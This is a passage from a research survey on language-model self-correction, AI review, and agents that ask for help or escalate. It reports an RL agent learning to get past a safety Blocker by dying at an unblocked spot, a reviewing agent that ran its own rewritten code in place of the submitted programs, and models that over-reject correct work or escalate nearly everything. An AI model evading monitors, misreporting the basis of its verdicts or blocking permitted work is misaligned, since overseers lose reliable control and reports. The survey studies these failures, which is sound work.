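Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, applied the same idea to plain errors. Tsui placed an error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. In the simplest case the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the inserted text gives the answer as 3. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this type, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

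blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot measures how much less often it recovers from an error in its own reply than from the same error in a user's message. A blind spot of 0 means that the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it can correct the same error from a user. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7 percent when it was in its own reply, giving a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57 percent. Its blind spot on the school mathematics problems was 33 percent. The average blind spot across fourteen openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent.

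Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers when the error was in the model's own reply. The last column shows results for a reasoning version of each model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

| Model | Unaided | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
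| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chat models, which are mostly polished answers. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of long reasoning traces, the typical example contained between 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

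Tsui also compared the internal activations of two small models as they read the same error in a user's message and in their own reply. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

### Missing ability and unused ability

If a model corrects a user's error but not the same error in its own reply, it is able to correct the error but fails to do so. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found further support for this in nine models in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. They also presented the same step as a user's message, a calculator result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these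 labels significantly increased the share of responses that explicitly rejected the step, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 tasks, which the researchers chose because the model failed to correct the error without an instruction to check.

When the researchers repeated the step inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate of Qwen2.5-72B rose by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the step's benefit when repeated outside that reasoning did not come merely from showing the model where the error was. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the correction rate from 17 to 3 percent.

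Relabelling the step barely changed the final answers, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. An overseer reading such a record would see a false statement followed by a correct answer, with no sign that the model had noticed the conflict. The label can also do harm. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a false claim from its stored memory in 3 percent of cases, but one sentence telling it to trust the memory without checking raised the rate to 70 percent.

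Tests with inserted errors probably exaggerate how much of a model's ability to correct errors goes unused. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models corrected only 4 to 11 percent, which are the errors they could have caught in their own work. They may have been unable to correct the rest. The average blind spot of 64.5 percent therefore does not mean that better prompting would fix two thirds of a model's mistakes.

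The errors that remain may also become harder to correct as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting, locating and correcting an error. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that weaker models make more shallow errors, while a stronger model's errors lie deeper in its reasoning.

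Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, argue that the blind spot depends on how errors spread through a model's internal state. As a model writes, its state at each step depends on the state before. For each step, a matrix describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over the whole text. The *spectral radius* of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When the product is applied repeatedly, small disturbances fade if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then distorts the state the model would need to detect it. They estimated ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which had a blind spot of 64.2 percent, and at 0.74 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B,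 which had one of 7.4 percent.

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory is a poor fit for the experiments it is meant to explain. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance of the model's internal state and a user's error as ordinary text, but in Tsui's benchmark the experimenter inserts both as text. Under the theory, a word such as "Wait" works if its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu concede that this threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, the only case where their theory predicts a blind spot. Their calculation for "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, at which the theory predicts no blind spot to repair. The measured link between ρ and the blind spot may be real, but the text models with a low ρ had all received reasoning training, which could explain both their low ρ and their blind-spot results.

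### What reflection changes

Reasoning models write "wait" and "let me double-check" unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to mark every point where a solution reached an answer. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

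Over 90 percent of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A model is right to confirm its first answer when that answer is correct, and these models' first answers often were. The chance that a wrong answer is followed by a right one is more informative. It was only 4 to 6 percent in two small models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces, regardless of what share of those traces contained a successful correction. The study does not cover mistakes that a model catches before it reaches any answer. The difference between these two kinds of correction may explain why reasoning models do well on Tsui's inserted errors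 but rarely overturn their own conclusions.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the training mostly improved their first answers. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Methods such as SCoRe instead train models to correct their answers.

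Much of the text in which reasoning models confirm their earlier work seems unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever a reasoning model gave it a low probability. Across five models, solutions became 8 to 19 percent shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. A reasoning model that has already checked its answer gains little from another "wait", though the word does help a chat model that would otherwise accept an obvious error.

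*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a more open task than solving mathematics problems, which have a single right answer. The models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. Each item needs an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Automatic graders identified the items that broke a rule, and each model then explained what had gone wrong and wrote replacements.

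When models reflected on their faulty test items and replaced them, the share of valid items rose from 23 to 44 percent. It would have reached 41 percent if each replacement had only the same 23 percent chance of being valid as a first attempt. Of the replacements that failed, 85 percent failed in the same way as the original, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance. OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying, submitted a riddle about lily pads that is already in the test, and then submitted it again. Models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others. The exact percentages are uncertain because the graders agreed only moderately with human raters. However, the models had an advantage over an agent working alone, because the graders had already told them which items were faulty.

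### Fresh context, a different model and outside evidence

The simplest way to remove self-attribution bias is to move the work into a fresh context before the model judges it. This doesn't help if the model lacks the ability to judge the work. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers already worked in a fresh context, and Claude Opus 4.5 still ranked finished patches little better than chance.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the remedy on 30 programs, documents and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent and missed 73 percent of the planted errors, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which was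 not significantly worse than the fresh session. The difference would have been significant if Song had included one run whose records could not be verified. Song planted the errors after the model had finished, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that bias is weakest for errors a model did not make.

A fresh start can also help an agent stuck on one part of a task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Sol reconstructing an existing program. After 8.2 hours, the agent used 52 of its next 55 checks to examine how code in different languages was coloured, which concerned only one of the 173 tests it was failing. Two new sessions that started from the same code checked many more features and passed additional tests within half an hour, while the old session gained none in that time. This was a single resumed run. On two other tasks, the old session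 kept improving, and a new one led early on by only about half a point.

Another option is to have a different model do the review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 percent of 116 programming problems without review. Reviewing its own code raised this to 84.5 percent, and a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised it to 89.7 percent, although neither reviewer could run the code. No reviewer, including GPT-5.5, improved the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, so using a different model was not enough to make the review useful. Claude may have reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts better because it was more skilled at these problems, not because it was a different model.

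Outside evidence, such as a failing test, can make up for a reviewer's lack of ability as well as its bias, but only if it concerns the work under review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that was allowed to run code reviewed 157 faulty programs and 143 correct ones. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2 percent of the correct ones. Six models given the same prompt rejected an average of 8.8 percent of the correct programs. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company as the agent, rejected 16.8 percent without tools, so the agent's strictness may not come from running code.

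The logs show that the agent rarely ran the programs it was reviewing. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that version, and it ran the program as submitted in just one. It rejected the program in all 171. An overseer who wants a verdict based on outside evidence has to check what the agent ran, or have a separate system run the tests on the original code.

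## Reinforcement learning agents that notice danger and call for help

A robot's mistakes take effect at once and some are permanent, whereas a reviewer can reject a faulty patch before it goes live. The robot therefore has to notice danger while it can still stop, or at least call for help once it is stuck. Researchers have built agents that do this in games, in simulated machines and, more recently, in real robots. Many of these agents are still learning while a person supervises them, which makes the problem harder because a learner normally finds out that an action is bad by trying it.

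### A classifier that imitates a human overseer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes, meaning anything the overseer would find unacceptable even on the first day of training. They had a person check each action the agent proposed in three Atari games. If the action looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward.

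After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed. The researchers set its threshold so that it would err toward blocking safe actions rather than letting catastrophic ones through.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose some outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight by the person and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

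An agent that was penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, because it forgot what it had learned and had to cause new ones to relearn it. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers both froze the agent's parameters and made it always take its most probable action. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remain safe while it is still learning.

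An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Probably few of the Blocker's training examples looked like this, and the agent began dying almost as often as an unsupervised one. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent explored at random and the reward reinforced whatever got past the Blocker, so it could learn this behavior without any intention to deceive.

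The cost in human time follows from a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation and about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the 120 examples of catastrophes that the Blocker needed took roughly four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that agents reach slowly, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year. They concluded that the method would not scale as it stood, and suggested calling the person only when the agent came near a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

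### Requesting a reset when stuck

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built an agent that decides when to call for help. Their method, PAINT, deals with *irreversible* states, which the agent cannot leave on its own. For example, a robot arm that has pushed a peg off the table cannot pick it up, but a person can.

When the agent calls, the person resets the scene and labels the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible. Every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first. Suppose the agent has worked for 25,000 steps and the peg fell at step 18,000. The person looks at step 12,500, where the peg is still on the table, and then at step 18,750, where it is on the floor. Each check halves the remaining range, so the person can label all 25,000 states with about 15 checks.

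A classifier trained on the labels estimates the probability R̂(s) that a state s is reversible. Its loss is −log R̂(s) for a reversible state and −log(1 − R̂(s)) for an irreversible one, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the peg is on the floor, which is an irreversible state, an estimate of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6 and an estimate of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9.

The labels and the classifier then change what the agent learns. The agent keeps a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the total discounted reward it expects after taking that action. Training moves the Q-value of an action that leads to state s′ towards

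target = R(s′) × [r + γQ(s′, a′)] + (1 − R(s′)) × (R_min − ε) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here a′ is the agent's next action, and R(s′) is the person's label if there is one and the classifier's estimate otherwise. For a reversible state, the target is the ordinary one. For an irreversible state, it is the value of receiving R_min − ε forever, which is slightly less than the worst possible reward, R_min. If R_min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that value is −10, so pushing the peg off the table has a lower value than anything the arm could do with the peg still on it.

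The agent requests a reset whenever R̂(s) falls below 0.5. It can take some random actions before the person steps in, which gives the classifier more examples of stuck states. In a simulated maze, the agent learned noticeably faster with this exploration.

All the tests were simulations. On two object-handling tasks, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets in about 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods, and it asked for help less often as it learned. In the maze, it used 3,260 labels, while safe-learning methods that need a label at every step would have used 200,000. A running robot, which gets stuck when it flips onto its back, needed about 750 resets, no more than a version that had a correct label at every step and could call for help as soon as it flipped.

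PAINT saves human attention, but the agent calls for help only after the peg has fallen. This makes later accidents less likely, but the method suits tasks in which a person can put things right afterwards. If irreversible states first appear well into training, the classifier may mislabel them as reversible and delay the request. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the agent can lose through classifier errors, but the bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, ε at 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 220, while the maximum possible return is 100.

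According to *UniIntervene* (2026), the main burden of supervising real-world robot learning is slow, unproductive exploration, so accidents may not be what takes up most of people's time. The paper's model estimates the value of the robot's situation, detects when progress is stalling, and steers the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier intervention. The robot succeeded more often and needed substantially fewer human interventions, leaving people to handle the cases the model can't resolve.

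### Requesting help when the outcome is uncertain

An agent could also call for help before anything has gone wrong, when its prospects are most uncertain. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) measures this uncertainty by the variance of the *return*, the total reward from the current state onward. The variance is low if every attempt from a state ends about equally well, and high if some succeed and others end in a fall. When it is high, an expert's advice could determine whether the agent succeeds.

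The agent can learn this variance in much the same way as it learns the value of a state. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the equations for an undiscounted task, extending work by Sobel from 1982. For a state x with reward r(x) and a probability P(y|x) of moving next to state y:

J(x) = r(x) + Σ P(y|x) J(y)

M(x) = r(x)² + 2r(x) Σ P(y|x) J(y) + Σ P(y|x) M(y)

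V(x) = M(x) − J(x)²

J is the expected return, M is the expected square of the return (its second moment) and V is the variance of the return. The equation for M comes from squaring the return, r + γG, where r is the reward at the current step and G is the discounted return from the next step onward. The square is r² + 2γrG + γ²G².

For example, a robot might receive a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for reaching its goal. From its starting position, it usually reaches the goal directly but sometimes slips onto a ledge. From there it either reaches the goal or falls, and a fall ends the attempt with no further reward.

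| State | Reward | What happens next | J | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | Goal 80%, ledge 20% | 7.8 | 71.6 | 10.8 |
| Ledge | −1 | Goal 50%, fall 50% | 4 | 41 | 25 |
| Goal | 10 | Attempt ends | 10 | 100 | 0 |

For the ledge, J is −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and M is 1 + 2 × (−1) × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 41, so V is 41 − 16 = 25. Calculating the variance directly from the two equally likely returns, 9 and −1, also gives 25. A robot that asks for help when the variance is 20 or more would act alone at the start and ask for help on the ledge.

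The second-moment formula that Singi and colleagues print is missing the factor r in the middle term. In this example, the printed formula would give the start a variance of 50 and the ledge 45, so the robot would be more inclined to call for help at the start, which is the wrong place. The omission may be only a misprint, because in two of their three test environments most of the states that the agent rated most uncertain matched those found by simulation. In the third, only one of the top five matched.

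The agents moved through grid worlds, two of them slippery and one in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. They learned their variance estimates without any expert. A comparison agent learned when to call the expert by making about 70,000 calls during training, with a small penalty for each. The two methods did equally well in a world with traps. The variance method did better in the world with limited sight when the agent had a budget of between two and eight calls. It did worse in a world with a risky shortcut, because the agent had learned its route without help and walked around the shortcut, while the comparison agent had learned to head for it and call the expert.

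### Danger that has become familiar

Variance is a poor measure of danger when failure is likely. On the ledge, the variance is 100p(1 − p), where p is the chance of reaching the goal, so it is zero if the robot always falls. If the robot falls 95 percent of the time, the variance drops to 4.75 and the robot no longer asks for help.

Methods that measure an agent's lack of experience can miss familiar dangers. EnsembleDAgger, for instance, calls a person when the agent is highly uncertain about what to do. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that this uncertainty can disappear after a few visits to a dangerous region, though the region is as dangerous as before. In a driving simulator, a trigger based on uncertainty was unlikely to request help when the car was already pointing the wrong way. A trigger that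 imitated people's past interventions requested help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

Xue and colleagues instead train a *gating agent* whose only decision is whether the learning agent or a person should be in control. When it calls, the person does three things:

- says whether the request was justified;
- takes control for a fixed number of steps;
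- says whether this intervention went better than the previous one.

A reward model learns from the comparisons to score behaviour. The gating agent's reward combines these scores with the person's verdicts on its requests. The agent uses this reward to estimate the long-term value of calling for help and of not calling, and calls when calling has the higher value. The learning agent receives −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for its other steps, so it learns to avoid whatever leads to a call. It doesn't copy the person, who may drive badly.

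The researchers tested the method in the driving simulator with students who had little or no experience with it, and added random control delays to make their driving worse. The table compares the method with the two other triggers and with RLIF, in which a person watches constantly. Every method had 20,000 training steps. Safety violations are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Steps needing a person | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
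|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty trigger | 17,300 | 55 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Imitated interventions | 9,400 | 66 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Constant watching (RLIF) | 20,000 | 63 | 3.9 | 19% |
| Gating agent | 7,900 | 51 | 5.8 | 40% |

The gating agent needed the least human time and produced the best driver, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. In training it had four fewer violations than the uncertainty trigger, averaged over three runs, and the finished driver had more violations per drive than the one trained under constant watching. Some of those extra violations may be because it drove further before failing. The person also judges only the requests that the gating agent makes, so the agent gets no direct feedback on the moments when it should have called for help and did not.

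A request for help is also wasted if the person can't improve the outcome. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert policy on 134 simulated missions in which people had guided an exploring robot. The policy learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. It called for help mostly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it expected an intervention to lead to a lot of progress.

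Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking objects that the robot had detected. One session had no alerts, one used the learned policy, and one used a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy raised 10.7 alerts per session and the rule raised 17.0. An intervention and further progress followed 63 percent of the learned policy's alerts and 47 percent of the rule's. The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned policy, 596 with the rule and 569 with no alerts. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, though they did not trust the robot significantly more.

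A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself without the person's help, so the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with an intervention. But on the real robot, more than a third of the learned policy's alerts had no measurable effect.

### A guarantee for agents with a mentor

An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to ruin forever, and an agent that knows nothing about its environment can find out which only by trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Because of it, no algorithm can guarantee good results without some further assumption. They assume that the agent can ask a *mentor*, who shows what action they would take in the current state.

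The agent acts for T steps in an unknown environment, with no resets and possibly infinitely many states. Its *regret* is the total reward the mentor would expect from the same starting point, minus the total the agent expects. If the mentor would go to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses reward at every later step, so the measure counts lasting damage in full. The theorem states that both the regret and the expected number of requests grow no faster than

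T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and, for the regret, a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so over longer and longer periods the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The theorem requires several things:

- The mentor's advice carries over to similar states. If the agent uses in one state the action that the mentor chose in another, the effect on what happens next differs from that of the right action by at most a constant times the distance between the two states.
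- The agent can measure the distance from its current state to the states in which the mentor advised it.
- The agent observes the state completely and knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's. This set must be simple enough to learn from examples, and under the weaker of two versions of this condition the environment must not concentrate too heavily on a few states.
- The mentor always answers. The mentor need not be optimal, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well.

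At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, based on past answers. It looks for the nearest state where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions. Visiting a dangerous place many times does not make it familiar under this rule, because only the mentor's answers count. This removes the weakness of the uncertainty triggers, provided the agent can measure distances between states correctly.

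For realistic tasks, the bound is too weak to be useful. Ignoring constants, with one dimension and a million steps it allows about 32,000 requests, or 3 percent of steps. With ten dimensions it allows about 530,000, and the rate would fall to 1 percent only after 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bound considerably. They also list as limitations the assumptions that the agent observes its environment completely, that the set of policies is known, and that distances are measured perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly would amount to detecting every unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to do.

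An earlier experiment shows how badly that detection can fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and continued to the wall, because it had learned to run right, not to fetch the coin. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

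The researchers let the agent ask an expert for its next action whenever it was uncertain which action to choose. This helped, but the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin and the level had failed to end. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because some of them came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin. An anomaly detector that compared the agent's internal features with those from training did only about as well as asking at random.

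To find the cause, the researchers trained two more programs on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. The program that received the screen image called the expert on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal features called more often when the coin was absent. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. Distances based on those features would make a misplaced coin look familiar, so the agent would never ask the mentor for advice. Agents built on language models also have to decide when to hand over to a person, and they could likewise fail to do so when the danger is something their training gave them no reason to notice.

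### Agents that slow their own learning

An agent can also monitor its training. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, note that an agent's performance sometimes collapses after a long period of stable learning, and that further training on bad signals can make the collapse worse. Their agent keeps a *trust* variable between 0 and 1 for its learning process, and "self-doubt" means only that this variable is low.

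Trust depends on the agent's *temporal-difference errors*, the differences between its value estimate for a state and the estimate implied by the next reward and state. When the variance of these errors is below its recent average, trust rises by a small amount. Otherwise, it falls by a larger amount. Trust scales the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. When trust is below a minimum level, the learning rate cannot rise above its normal value.

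The researchers tested the idea on agents that had already learned well, starting from 23 saved points in training. They caused collapses by randomly reversing the sign of the learning signal, so that good actions looked bad and vice versa. They then removed the disturbance and compared recovery with and without the controller. The controller gave a better final return in 13 of the 23 cases and a more efficient recovery in 12. If the controller made no difference, it would still give a better final return in at least 13 cases about a third of the time, by chance.

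It looked most useful after moderate collapses, where it recovered more efficiently in 75 percent of cases, but there were only eight such collapses. After mild collapses, it recovered more efficiently in only 36 percent of cases. These results are much weaker than the significant reduction in late training failures described in the paper's abstract.

The experiments also leave the proposed warning signal, the variance of the errors, largely untested. According to the paper, the controller responded to a collapse based on the return rather than this variance. It cut the learning rate by 15 percent whenever the return dropped sharply from one update to the next. An overseer could read this sign of trouble from the training log without any help from the agent.

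## Language-model agents deciding whether to act, stop or hand over

An agent that can estimate its own chance of success still needs a rule for using the estimate. The coding agent at the online shop might estimate an 85 percent chance that its patch is correct. Whether it should submit the patch or hand it to the developer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how valuable the developer's time is.

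### The escalation threshold

Suppose a wrong action costs c_w, a human review costs c_l, and the reviewer always gets the answer right. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while escalation always costs c_l. Escalation is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, or

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a faulty patch costs the shop $100 and a review costs $10, the agent should act without review only when the probability p that the patch is correct is above 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. At p = 0.95, acting costs $5 on average, which is less than a review. At p = 0.85, it costs $15, so the agent should hand the patch over. If the reviewer is right only 95 percent of the time, the reviewer's errors raise the average cost of handing over from $10 to $15, and the threshold drops to 0.85.

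The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose it states 0.92 for patches that are right 70 percent of the time. It calculates that acting costs $8 per patch on average, less than the $10 for review, so it submits them all. The actual average is $30, so the shop loses $20 per patch compared with review, or $20,000 on a thousand patches.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost for a calibrated agent. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent that overstates its chances by 0.22 in effect uses a threshold of 0.68. When errors are expensive, overconfidence can cost more than underconfidence. A needless review wastes at most $10, while submitting a patch that is certain to fail costs $90 more than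 having it reviewed.

### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on yes-or-no questions with recorded human answers. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of questions, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a secondary check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

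Each question came with a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared questions with different stated accuracies and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this the model's *implicit threshold*.

| Model | Implicit threshold (%) |
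|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100 |

On the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100 would escalate most questions even if the hint gave its accuracy as 100%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt didn't mention costs. But at the shop's prices, GPT-5-mini would tend to submit patches with an expected cost of up to $47, and Llama 3.3 70B would send the developer nearly everything. A developer can't guess the threshold from a model's size or maker, since the thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points.

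The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But its estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The inference assumes that removing the hint changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy and not its general caution, which the researchers can't confirm from this experiment.

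Two changes to the set-up helped, mostly when combined. The researchers told the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75 percent confidence the best threshold for answering, and they gave the models more room to reason. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions about whether to escalate.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
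|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on written examples worked better still. The examples read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film questions, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 percent. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The training taught the model to apply the rule, but a deployed agent would still need a reliable estimate of its accuracy, and agents' confidence in the middle of a task is usually a poor guide to that.

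### Recognising when not to act

Outside such experiments, an agent rarely receives a stated accuracy. It has to recognise from the request, or from what its tools return, that it should not go ahead. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete one of them, but should refuse or ask for clarification on the other because it has a problem such as a missing parameter, a contradiction or a broken tool.

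A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 percent. The 17 models scored between 33.0 percent (GPT-4o) and 59.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

| Model | Correct when it should act (%) | Correct when it should abstain (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
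| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

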